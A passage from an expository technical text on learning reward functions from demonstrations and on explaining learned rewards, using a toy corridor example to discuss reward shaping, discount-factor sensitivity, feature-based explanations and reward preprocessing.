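A reward of 1,000 for waiting at Start is harmless as long as every episode begins at Door. If someone later places the agent at Start, it will wait there forever, collecting a discounted total reward of 10,000.

The demonstrations provide no evidence for or against that 1,000. According to Skalse and colleagues, when the old and new environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the tendencies of the learning program. A program that penalizes large rewards would probably assign zero to states it has no data about, while a neural network would extrapolate from the states it has seen. A viewer can't judge the zeros or the extrapolated values by how well the reward fits the demonstrations. Leaving these entries out of a display would prevent false alarms in the old environment but cause viewers to miss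 problems in the new one, so it is probably better to show them marked "no data."

### A different discount factor

At a discount factor of 0.9, a viewer who objects that A, the shaped version of T, pays the agent to stand at Door is raising a false alarm. Waiting there forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), and leaving is worth 11, so waiting is better when

1/(1 − γ) > 11, which means γ > 10/11, or about 0.909.

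Above that value, the viewer's objection is correct. A also fails when the discount factor is too low. Advancing twice from Start is worth −9 + 11γ, which is negative when γ is below 9/11 (about 0.818), so the agent never leaves Start.

| γ | Leave Door at once | Wait at Door forever | From Start: advance twice | Best behavior from Start under A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11 | 5 | −0.2 | Stay at Start |
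| 0.90 | 11 | 10 | 0.9 | Advance twice |
| 0.91 | 11 | 11.11 | 1.01 | Enter Door and stay |
| 0.95 | 11 | 20 | 1.45 | Enter Door and stay |

For every discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the best policy under T is to advance twice. B, which gives a reward of 0.15 for waiting at Door, causes trouble when γ is high, whereas A does so when γ is low. Waiting forever under B is worth 0.15/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 whenever γ is below 0.85. At γ = 0.8, B is therefore harmless, but A leaves the agent stuck at Start. A label for A could give the range in which it is safe: "Same best policy as T for γ between 0.82 and 0.90."

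The problem comes from the fixed 0.9 in the shaping formula. A adds 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to T, but at a new discount factor γ′ the harmless addition would be γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The difference is (0.9 − γ′)Φ(s′), which equals 10(γ′ − 0.9) for every step that ends at Door, because Φ(Door) is −10. At 0.91, A is therefore equivalent to T plus a bonus of 0.1 for each of those steps. Waiting forever earns a discounted total of 1.11 in bonuses, more than the 1 for leaving.

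With a larger potential, even a smaller change in the discount factor can be dangerous. If Φ(Door) is −1,000, the reward is −900 for entering Door, 1,001 for leaving it and 100 for waiting there. At 0.9 this reward is still equivalent to T. At 0.901, waiting forever is worth 100/0.099, or about 1,010, which is more than the 1,001 for leaving, so the agent stays. Skalse and Abate use the same mechanism to prove that, in any environment where actions affect what happens next, data can't guarantee a safe transfer to any other discount factor, however close. They measure the difference between rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations equally well can be 1 apart at the new discount factor. The same is true for any change in the transition probabilities.

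### Learning with the wrong assumptions

So far, the learning program has been given accurate descriptions of the demonstrator's environment and discount factor. In practice, these are often guesses. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and behavioral research suggests that people don't discount by a constant factor. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can prevent a program from recovering even the optimal policies. The proof left open whether a small mistake would cause only a small error.

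According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), if the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, no guarantee can keep the error in the learned reward below 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. When the agent's discount factor differs from the demonstrator's, the limit is 0.5 because two possible true rewards can produce the same demonstrations but be 1 apart at the agent's discount factor. The program gets the same data in both cases and returns the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

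Suppose a person has reward A and a discount factor of 0.95, and so prefers to stand at Door. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer a reward that makes standing at Door best at 0.9. But A favors leaving at 0.9, so the program gets the person's preference at that discount factor backward.

Often the damage is much smaller. If the person has reward T and a discount factor of 0.95, a Boltzmann-rational demonstration shows a gap of 0.05 between leaving Door and waiting there, instead of the 0.1 expected with a discount factor of 0.9. A program that assumes 0.9 and sets the rewards for waiting to 0 will learn 0.5 for leaving Door and 0.025 for entering it. The learned reward is roughly half of T, and the best policy is still to advance twice. The theorem covers the worst case, which involves large entries that cancel at one discount factor but not at another.

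Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed behavior can have effects just as large. With β at 1, demonstrators with rewards 0.001 × T and −0.001 × T both leave Door almost exactly half the time, although the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Ruling out such tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, because adding the same large potential shaping to both rewards makes them as big as one likes without changing the behavior.

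Skalse and Abate suggest a way to get better guarantees. If true rewards tend to be simple, and the program prefers simple rewards, the method only needs to be reliable among simple rewards. That would rule out many of the extreme examples, if people's actual rewards are simple in the same sense.

### Training that misses the best policy

Even if nothing about the environment changes, equivalent rewards can produce different agents when training misses the best policy.

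Q-learning, a standard method, shows how this happens. The program keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action just taken toward the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. Rawat and Rust point out that the program is guaranteed to find the right values only if it keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. A greedier program might start all its estimates at 0, replace the old estimate completely after each step, always take the action with the highest estimate and break ties at random.

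Trained on T, this program finds the way to Goal. It wanders until it happens to leave Door, then raises its estimate for that move to 1. The next time it advances from Start, it raises its estimate for that move to 0.9, and from then on it always advances.

The program fails when trained on A. Its first advance from Start gives −9, and since its estimates at Door are still 0, it records advancing as worth −9. If it then waits at Door, it gets 1 and keeps waiting there from then on. If it leaves Door, it gets 11 and the episode ends. In the next episode it compares −9 for advancing with 0 for waiting, and stays at Start for good. Advancing a second time would correct the estimate to −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9, but the program never advances again.

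A and T rank all policies in the same order, so this failure can occur even when two rewards meet the stricter standard of the previous section. The trained agent also doesn't maximize A, the reward it was trained on. Occasional random actions would fix the problem. So would setting the initial estimates at Door to 10 instead of 0, which would make the program learn from A exactly as it does from T.

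Other shaping makes learning easier, which is why designers use it. If Φ is each state's optimal value under T (0.9 at Start and 1 at Door), the shaped reward is 0 for every advance, −0.09 for waiting at Start and −0.1 for waiting at Door. The hasty program then needs to try each wait at most once, and even an agent that considered only its next reward would behave perfectly. A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but a rough guess at them can still help.

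Imperfect training can also hide a real fault. If the hasty program trains on B and happens to leave Door on its first visit, it records 1 for leaving and never learns that waiting gives a bonus. A person watching would see the agent walk straight to Goal and might approve B. A later version that explored more would find the bonus and stand at Door forever.

### Demonstrations from more than one environment

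Demonstrations under varied conditions can help to choose between rewards if the changes expose differences between them. At a discount factor of 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behaves identically under T and A. But at 0.8, with β at 1, the demonstrator would leave Door 55 percent of the time under T and 77 percent under A.

In the corridor, two demonstrators with different known discount factors determine the reward completely. Any reward that fits both must be a shaped version of the true one at each discount factor, with a potential Φ for each. Shaping adds −Φ(Door) to the reward for leaving Door at either discount factor, so the two potentials must be equal there. It adds (γ − 1)Φ(Door) to the reward for waiting at Door, and this can be the same at both discount factors only if Φ(Door) is 0. The same argument then shows that Φ(Start) is 0.

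Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this for two maximum-entropy demonstrators who share a reward but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. Their condition was hard to check in practice. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent one that a computer can check directly. For rewards that depend on the state and action, each demonstrator alone leaves one free number per state. With |S| states, two demonstrators leave 2|S| unknowns, and the requirement that both have the same reward gives an equation for every state and action. The reward is determined up to an added constant exactly when

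rank [I − γ₁P¹ₐ, I − γ₂P²ₐ] = 2|S| − 1,

with one block of rows for each action a. P¹ₐ and P²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments, and the rank is the number of independent equations. The condition extends to three or more demonstrators.

The condition requires accurate transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that very small errors in estimated probabilities can change the rank, so they also developed a separate test for approximate tables. The condition also requires correct discount factors, which are hard to know when the demonstrators are people.

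Some rewards stay undetermined no matter how many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or a stock market. For example, a reward might include an extra 5 on every rainy day. Since no action affects the rain, this bonus changes no decision, and no demonstration can reveal it. It is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the variable. But a trading program might learn its reward from small investors, who can't move share prices, and end up with an arbitrary bonus for high prices. If it then manages enough money to move those prices, it has a reason to push them up.

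An agent doesn't always need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two demonstrators produces an optimal agent in a third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

### Restricting the form of the reward

Another remedy is to allow fewer kinds of reward, for example only those that depend on the state and action alone. This rules out successor redistribution, and with it the pair (10, −8), but Skalse and colleagues caution that it still allows shaping. In an environment without randomness, such as the corridor, it allows all shaping, because the state and action determine the next state. It also allows A, which depends only on the state and action.

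Far fewer rewards fit if the reward can depend only on the state. Rolland and colleagues note that one demonstrator can determine such a reward, up to a constant, under the same condition that lets two discount factors determine a state-action reward in a single environment. The corridor meets this condition. For demonstrations based on T at a discount factor of 0.9, the only state-based reward that fits is −1/9 for every step taken from Start or Door, which is T with a potential of 10/9 in both states. Most people would find it easy to read this reward as a small penalty for each step until the agent arrives. It also gives the correct optimal policy at every other discount factor.

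The state-based reward fails if someone adds a trapdoor at Start that ends the episode. Under T, falling through is worth 0 and walking to Goal is worth 0.9. Under the state-based reward, falling through is worth -0.11 and walking to Goal is worth -0.21, so the agent takes the trapdoor. The program's assumption that the reward depends only on the state was wrong, because T rewards reaching Goal in particular. The original corridor could not have revealed this mistake, because Goal was the only way out.

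A program can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. Rolland and colleagues show that the weights are easier to determine when there are fewer features. A person can also read each weight as the importance of its feature. Here too, the learned reward transfers reliably only if the true reward has the assumed form.

### Carrying a reward into a new environment

When no further data are available, someone has to choose among the rewards that fit the behavior. Lazzati and Metelli observe in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that many methods take any reward that fits and use it in the new environment. This works if the method happens to pick the true reward, but experiments have found that it often fails.

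*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the learner does have data about the new environment, but no demonstrations of good behavior there. For example, engineers might record expert drivers on a closed test track and want a car to drive well on city streets. The two environments share a reward but may differ in their transition probabilities, discount factors and preference for random behavior. Hao and colleagues first choose one of the rewards that fit by specifying the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. The econometricians' remedy of setting the rewards for waiting to 0 is one way to do this.

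The obvious method estimates this reward from the demonstrations and then treats it as correct when training in the new environment, so any error in the equations for the old environment passes directly into the new policy. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together. With unlimited data the two methods give the same answer, but with limited data the joint method cancels the main effect of that error. Other errors remain, including those from limited data about the new environment. Tests in a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, agreed with the theory.

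The joint method makes better use of limited data, but it can't correct a bad choice of which rewards to hold fixed. If the demonstrator's true reward is T, setting the rewards for waiting to 0 recovers T, and the agent will go to Goal at any new discount factor. If the true reward is A, the same choice still recovers T, so at a discount factor of 0.95 the agent would leave Door although the demonstrator would want it to stay.

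## Explaining a reward through its inputs and features

A learned reward often transfers badly because it depends on the wrong features. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) gives the example of a program that learns to drive by watching people. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever a driver brakes, so the program may learn to reward braking when the indicator is on. This reward fits the demonstrations, although the indicator isn't why people brake. A viewer who saw that the reward depends on the indicator would know what to fix.

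In the corridor, a viewer can check for this by reading four numbers. But many learned rewards are neural networks that turn an image into a number, and a person can learn very little from their weights. Michaud and colleagues therefore adapted tools that others had used to explain neural networks, including the policies of trained agents. They expected rewards to be easier to explain than policies, much as a passenger going to the airport through an unfamiliar city knows the destination but can't predict the turns.

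### Saliency, occlusion and hand-made inputs

Gradient saliency calculates how much a slight change in each input would change the reward for one step of behavior. For an image, the result is a map in which the brightest pixels have the largest effect.

An occlusion map shows how much blurring each region of the image on its own changes the reward. It suits detailed images, where an object covers many pixels and changing a single pixel may not affect the reward.

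Researchers can also make inputs by hand, including situations that would never occur naturally, and see what reward the network gives them. Michaud and colleagues used the maps to guess what a reward depends on, then tested the guess with hand-made inputs. These tests give more detail than the maps but take longer to prepare. The team also tried four more elaborate attribution methods, which performed poorly on these rewards.

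### A reward for making the goal disappear

In the first experiment, an agent moves around a grid toward a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the block, and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained a network to predict this reward from two 11-by-11 grayscale images, from before and after each step. They gave it the correct reward for every step of an expert agent's episodes. Learning from correct rewards should be easier than learning from people's judgments, which are noisy and often biased.

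The environment's code finds the goal in the image from before the step and checks whether the agent covers it in the image from after. The saliency maps showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image, so it couldn't be using this rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it instead gave 0 if a goal block was visible after the step and 1 if not. In ordinary episodes the block disappears only when the agent covers it, so both rules give the same rewards.

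The hand-made inputs supported the guess:

| Hand-made situation | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | About 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent has just reached one | 1 | About 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Well below 0 |

Michaud and colleagues then tried the network in a new environment with a goal block in both corners. The network gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly less than 0 otherwise, while the true reward is 1 at a goal and 0 otherwise. Yet in both the old and new environments, agents trained on the learned reward got almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward, probably because reaching a goal still gave a higher learned reward than any other step.

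Rejecting the reward because of the hand-made tests would have been a mistake in both environments. It would be the right decision in a third environment, which Michaud and colleagues describe but didn't build, where an object removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would draw the agent to this object, and the agent's true return would be 0. The viewer therefore needs to know whether anything in the intended environment can make a goal block disappear before the agent gets to it.

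### Atari games with and without the score

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks to predict the reward in two Atari games, where the true reward is 1 for scoring and 0 otherwise. In Breakout, the player scores by bouncing a ball against a wall of blocks, so it makes sense that the occlusion maps showed the learned reward depending mostly on the ball's position. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display.

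The difference comes from when each game updates its displayed score. Seaquest updates it on the same step as the reward, so the network only has to detect that some pixels have changed, but Breakout updates it one step later, which is too late to help. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network still gave the right rewards at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became very noisy.

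The table shows the true returns of agents trained with and without the score on the screen. The learned rewards came from images that included the score. The last column compares the two agents in each row.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
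| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

The occlusion maps correctly predicted which network's output would change, but not which agent would perform worse. Without the score, the agent trained on the noisy Seaquest reward came closer to its counterpart, while the Breakout agent fell slightly further behind. Each return is a single figure with no margin of error, so these shifts may be due to chance. Still, the Seaquest reward remained useful after losing the input it depended on most. The Breakout reward looked accurate in both versions, yet agents trained on it earned less than 40 percent of the return of agents trained on the true reward.

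### Treating every change as equally important

Michaud and colleagues conclude that the tools can't predict behavior because they treat all changes in output as equally important. For example, scaling up all the rewards changes the output greatly but leaves the best policy the same. The policy may change a lot if the rewards of the best and second-best states are swapped, even though the output changes very little.

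The corridor shows the same problem. Suppose a network has one input for each of the four steps, set to 1 when that step happens and 0 otherwise. The gradient for each input is then the reward for that step. A saliency map of A, the harmless shaped version of T, would highlight the 11 for leaving Door and the −9 for entering it. A map of B would highlight the 1 for leaving Door, with only a faint mark for the 0.15 that keeps the agent there forever.

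Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. That description seems slightly generous, since the map of B would make the important entry look minor. But they warn that the tools may miss problems and could give engineers a false sense of security. They suggest basing new methods on the mathematics of rewards. Later researchers have tried rewriting a reward in a simpler equivalent form before displaying it.

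### Reading feature weights

A person can understand a reward more easily if its inputs already have names, as they do in a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each feature φ measures something about the state, such as the distance to a laptop, and has a weight w. Researchers also use named features to check the reward models behind language models, as Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues do in *SEAL*.

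The size of a weight depends on the feature's units, so a larger weight doesn't necessarily mean that the feature matters more. A weight of 0.5 per meter is the same as 0.005 per centimeter. A feature's influence on behavior also depends on how often the agent can collect its reward. B is 1 times "leaves Door" plus 0.15 times "waits at Door." A viewer who ranks these features by weight will correctly put leaving first but wrongly predict that the agent leaves, because the ranking doesn't show that the agent can collect the waiting reward repeatedly.

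Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah at MIT ran a series of experiments on how well people understand explanations of rewards. Their plan, in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), covers both feature-based and behavior-based explanations. They wanted to help people teach robots, since a person who understands the gaps in what an agent has learned can teach it more efficiently.

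*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) is the main comparison of reward explanations. It sorts them by the type of information they give and tests a broad range of them on people. When the reward had more features, people understood it less well and reported a higher workload. Giving the reward information directly was effective with few features or many, but giving all or nearly all of it also increased workload. Abstractions, which combine related features into groups, helped people understand the reward better than anything except direct information. For rewards with many features, abstractions also reduced workload, and people rated them more favorably.

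The value of direct information depends on what counts as understanding. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches the agent's. A factor analysis, which looks for scores that rise and fall together, found two components, feature alignment (agreement about the features and their weights) and policy alignment (agreement about the behavior that follows from them). Someone could do well on feature alignment by copying the weights from the display. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people who saw only the reward functions were right 65 percent of the time when choosing which reward would lead to a better policy.

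Sanneman also varied how many tasks people had to do at once and how many agents were involved. The experiments again suggested a trade-off between giving people complete information and limiting their workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but the right feature groups depended on the setting and the user.

### Letting a program choose the groups

In the 2022 study, the researchers made the groups by hand. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, had a program choose them instead. It looks for the grouping that maximizes

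I(Y; Z) − λ I(X; Z).

Here X is an input, such as a square on a map, Y is its reward, and Z is its group. I(Y; Z) is how many bits of information the group gives about the reward. I(X; Z), which Sanneman and colleagues call complexity, is how many bits the group gives about which input it contains. Complexity is 0 when every square is in one group and 2 bits when the squares are split into four groups of equal size. λ sets the penalty for complexity, so raising it produces fewer, larger groups.

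Distortion, a separate measure, is the average squared error from replacing each reward with the average of its group.

Sanneman and colleagues tested these measures in two domains. The first was a 5-by-5 grid with a reward between −1 and 1 on every square. The rewards were either random or highest at a single square and steadily lower with distance from it. The second domain was a set of 122 colors, where the reward either equaled the amount of blue in the color or jumped up and down as blue increased. To vary distortion separately from complexity, they also grouped squares by row or column and colors by their amount of red.

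Each participant saw a heat map of the groups and answered two kinds of question. One was to rank squares or colors by importance. The score is the number of pairwise comparisons shared by the person's ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appear in either. The other was to draw the best path across a 5-by-5 grid, from one corner to the opposite one, using exactly nine squares. Its score is

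1 − (best return − person's return) / (best return − worst return).

Excluding incomplete or inattentive responses left 45 people in each domain. The table gives the correlations, where −1 or 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| Reward | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
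| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colors, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colors, with jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined both rewards in each domain and adjusted for differences between people, workload rose significantly with complexity in both.

The strong correlations for ranking are unsurprising, because a person who accurately copies the order shown on an inaccurate map will give an inaccurate ranking. Drawing a path is closer to predicting behavior, and for that task, distortion was informative only in the grid. Sanneman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some people found the best path through the colors by luck, even when the groups were uninformative. The color heat map was also separate from the grid where people drew the path, so they had to translate between the two.

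### Low distortion and the wrong behavior

Distortion has the same weakness as saliency, because it counts every error in the reward equally, whether or not the error affects behavior. In the path task, for example, suppose the center square is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0. Two groups, the center and everything else, describe this reward perfectly and make it clear that the path should go through the center.

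If we color the grid like a checkerboard, with the corners and the center white, and add 10 to every black square, every allowed path gains 40 because it crosses exactly four black squares. A path through the center is now worth 41 and any other path 40, so the best paths are the same as before. This is potential shaping without a discount, with a potential of −40 at the start that rises to 0 at the end. The change is harmless only because the task allows exactly nine squares. With longer paths, an agent could collect more reward by visiting more black squares.

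The shaping left behavior unchanged but completely changed the groups. With two groups, separating black squares from white ones now gives the lowest distortion. The center is grouped with the other white squares, so people can no longer learn from the display how to choose a path. Yet distortion is only 0.037, and the groups account for more than 99 percent of the variation in reward. The grouping program would also separate the colors, because a square's color gives about 1 bit of information about its reward, while knowing whether it is the center gives only 0.24 bits.

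Grouping can also hide a fault. If a display of B can use only two groups, distortion is lowest when one group contains only leaving Door and the other contains the remaining three steps. The rewards for those three steps, 0, 0 and 0.15, all become 0.05. Distortion is less than 0.004, but a bonus of 0.05 per wait is harmless, so the display would show a reward that works.

For someone interested in behavior, a better measure would be the return lost by acting on the displayed reward. In the corridor, an agent trained on the two-group version of B would get a return of 0.9 from Start, measured under B itself, instead of the 1.35 it could get by waiting at Door. Sanneman and colleagues already use lost return to score people's paths, but not to choose the groups.

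### Naming one feature or showing the robot

An explanation can name only the feature that is in doubt instead of summarizing the whole reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method that does this for robots learning from demonstrations. If people carry a coffee cup past a laptop at very different distances, they may not care about the distance, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The demonstrations look the same either way. The method looks for features that vary unusually widely, and the robot asks for new demonstrations with a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop."

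Merker and colleagues compared naming the feature with watching the robot. Twelve people taught a real robot arm to carry a mug across a table under three conditions: no guidance, watching the robot act on its current reward, or receiving a message that named the feature. Everyone knew in advance that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The message always named the right feature, so the study tested the explanation and not the method for finding the feature.

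After watching the robot, people often misidentified the feature that needed more attention. They overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the right feature after reading the message, but the message had told them which one it was. The results are some evidence that watching an agent can leave people unsure what is wrong with its reward, even when they know every feature that matters.

The effect on the learned reward is less clear. The measure was the true reward of the behavior that the learned reward ranked highest, as a share of the possible range. It rose by 0.021 after messages, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. However, after a message, the learning program gave more weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that people had attended to it. Without this weighting, the measure fell by 0.017 after messages. With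 the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were not significant. The gain therefore came largely from how the program interpreted the demonstrations.

The messages didn't significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred the messages, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching said it was easier to make a small correction to a path the robot had already shown.

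### Splitting an action's value into parts

A list of weights doesn't show how rewards add up over time. Reward decomposition does, by splitting the value of each action into the expected return from each part of the reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s under the agent's own policy. A display shows one bar for each part of this value, and the viewer can compare the bars for different actions. In one common design, a neural network has a separate output for each part and learns them all together.

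In the corridor, this would reveal the fault in B, which combines a reward for reaching Goal with a bonus for waiting. At Door, the bars for leaving are 1 for the goal reward and 0 for the bonus. The bars for waiting are 0 and 1.5. The bonus's weight of 0.15 looked minor, but it produces the largest bar because an agent that maximizes B will keep waiting forever.

Whether the bars prevent a false alarm about A depends on how someone divides the reward. If they separate T from the shaping, the shaping bar at Door is 10 whether the agent leaves now or waits a step first, so a viewer comparing the two actions can ignore it. The T bar is 1 for leaving and 0.9 for waiting. If they instead separate the penalty for entering Door from the rewards collected there, the bars for advancing at Start are −9 and 9.9, and the viewer again has to work out that a frightening penalty makes no difference. A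 person with only the learned reward wouldn't know which part of it is shaping.

Evidence from people suggests that reward bars work best alongside other explanations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game. Each group saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

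### Showing what would have happened otherwise

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) combines reward bars with videos of actions the agent didn't take. The method forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its usual policy for seven more steps. The video shows the result next to what the agent actually chose to do.

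Three agents were trained to drive on a simulated highway. Each got a different reward for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the rightmost lane, and all had the same penalty for crashing.

| Agent | Changing lanes | High speed | Rightmost lane | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 5 | −3 |

People watched four scenes of each agent and then said which of two rewards the agent prioritized, for example high speed or changing lanes. Amitai and colleagues chose scenes in which the two courses of behavior ended in states of very different value to the agent. In the first study, 115 people each saw only one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw all three types that explain individual decisions. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

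| Explanation | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video summary | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Alternative and bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either part alone in both studies. In the second study, people always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem.

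The scores are harder to judge in absolute terms. Amitai and colleagues say that people who saw only the alternative videos or only the reward bars did better than random guessing. But people scored below 50% with either explanation alone, so this can be correct only if the questions offered more than two answers. People who saw both explanations still got more than a third of the answers wrong, with only three rewards to compare.

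The corridor suggests why the two explanations work well together. C is the same as T except for a penalty of 3 for waiting at Door. If someone forces an agent at Door to wait once, it leaves on the next step under either reward, so the videos are identical. Reward bars would show the difference, because the value of waiting is 0.9 under T and −2.1 under C. Videos show what the agent will do, which people would otherwise have to work out from the bars. The highway videos had a similar problem when the researchers chose scenes in a different way. After one forced action, the agents quickly returned to their original path, and the two videos looked almost the same.

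The questions were also about the order of the rewards, not future behavior. A person could answer them all correctly and still wrongly expect B's agent to leave Door. To test for that mistake, researchers would have to ask people what an agent will do in a scene they haven't watched.

People's own impressions were a poor guide to which explanation worked. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and one called it too confusing. Confidence didn't differ significantly between the explanations in either study. In the first study, people who saw only the ordinary video summary gave the fewest correct answers but had the highest average satisfaction of the four groups, though the difference in satisfaction wasn't significant.

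## Rewriting the reward in a simpler equivalent form

A saliency map of A highlights the −9 and the 11, although neither number affects what the agent does in the corridor. Since A is a shaped version of T, a program could remove these numbers by converting A back into T and displaying T instead. Jenner and Gleave call this approach reward preprocessing. The program searches the rewards that are equivalent to the learned one and displays the one that is easiest to read, so nobody needs to know T beforehand.

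### A class, a cost and a search

The designer of the display first decides which rewards count as equivalent. Jenner and Gleave chose potential shaping because it preserves the ranking of policies for any transition probabilities. They suggest larger classes, such as ones that include successor redistribution, when the reward will be used in only one known environment. They left out positive scaling because their pictures can show rewards of any size. Allowing it would also have prevented a search for small rewards from settling on an answer, since multiplying a reward by 0.001 always makes it smaller.

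The designer then chooses a cost J, a number that is low when a reward is easy to read. The program looks for the cheapest reward in the class:

r′ = the reward r̂ equivalent to r with the lowest J(r̂).

For potential shaping, this means finding the potential Φ that minimizes

J(r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)).

Φ is a table with one number per state in a small grid, and usually a small neural network in a larger environment. The program improves Φ by gradient descent, making many small changes that each lower the loss. This requires only the learned reward's output for each step in the environment, so the method works with any kind of reward model.

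Jenner and Gleave tried two cost functions. The sparsity cost is the average size of the rewards, |r|, over a chosen set of steps. It favors rewards that are close to zero almost everywhere, so that a viewer can concentrate on the few that aren't. The smoothness cost is the average difference between the rewards of consecutive steps. It favors rewards whose trend a viewer can follow. Each cost also has a logarithmic version, which for sparsity is log(1 + |r|).

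Counting the nonzero rewards would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent can't minimize a count, and noise leaves hardly any learned reward at exactly zero.

The displayed reward is equivalent to the learned one. Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos had earlier explained rewards by fitting a simpler model to them, but such a model is usually only an approximation and can leave out an entry like the 0.15 in B.

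### Results on grids and a car

The first tests used a 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarded goal square. Jenner and Gleave shaped the reward using the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials. With either cost, preprocessing returned a reward that looked close to the original every time. Preprocessing also worked on a reward for following a diagonal path to the goal. That reward is nonzero on many squares, so its sparsity cost is fairly high, but the shaped versions have an even higher one.

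The other environment was mountain car, a standard problem where a weak car must build up speed to climb out of a valley. The car has infinitely many possible steps, so Jenner and Gleave plotted the reward over time during an expert's drives. When they shaped the true reward with simple linear potentials, preprocessing with the logarithmic costs recovered the true reward exactly, apart from a constant shift. With more complicated shaping, the result was still much simpler than the shaped reward.

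Learned rewards were harder to simplify. Jenner and Gleave trained some from artificial preferences and others from expert demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward by telling the expert's behavior apart from the agent's. In the grids, the rewards learned from preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal square tended to stand out a little more. The AIRL rewards were even further from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference.

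In mountain car, preprocessing made the rewards learned from preferences significantly simpler but left some noise. The improvement was largest when the artificial judges gave credit for progress, as people often do. Jenner and Gleave judged all these pictures themselves, so the results don't show how much preprocessing helps other viewers.

### Leftover noise as evidence of error

The grid pictures show about 500 rewards, five per square (one for staying and one for each direction). The potential has only about 100 numbers, one per square. Shaping can therefore cancel at most about a fifth of a set of unrelated errors, however well the program searches.

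Jenner and Gleave conclude that the leftover noise in mountain car probably reflects actual errors in the learned reward. A failed search is a less likely explanation, because in their tests with hand-shaped rewards the same search produced clean curves when a clean equivalent existed.

An error in the reward doesn't always affect behavior, though. Suppose a program learns a reward of 0.02 for entering Door, −0.01 for waiting at Start, 0.97 for leaving Door and 0.03 for waiting there. No shaping can turn these numbers into T, but the agent still goes straight to Goal because 0.97 is more than 10 × 0.03. Preprocessing would also leave in place any noise on unreachable steps, which doesn't change what the agent does. A noisy picture is therefore a good reason to investigate a reward further, but not enough to reject it.

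### Different costs give different readings

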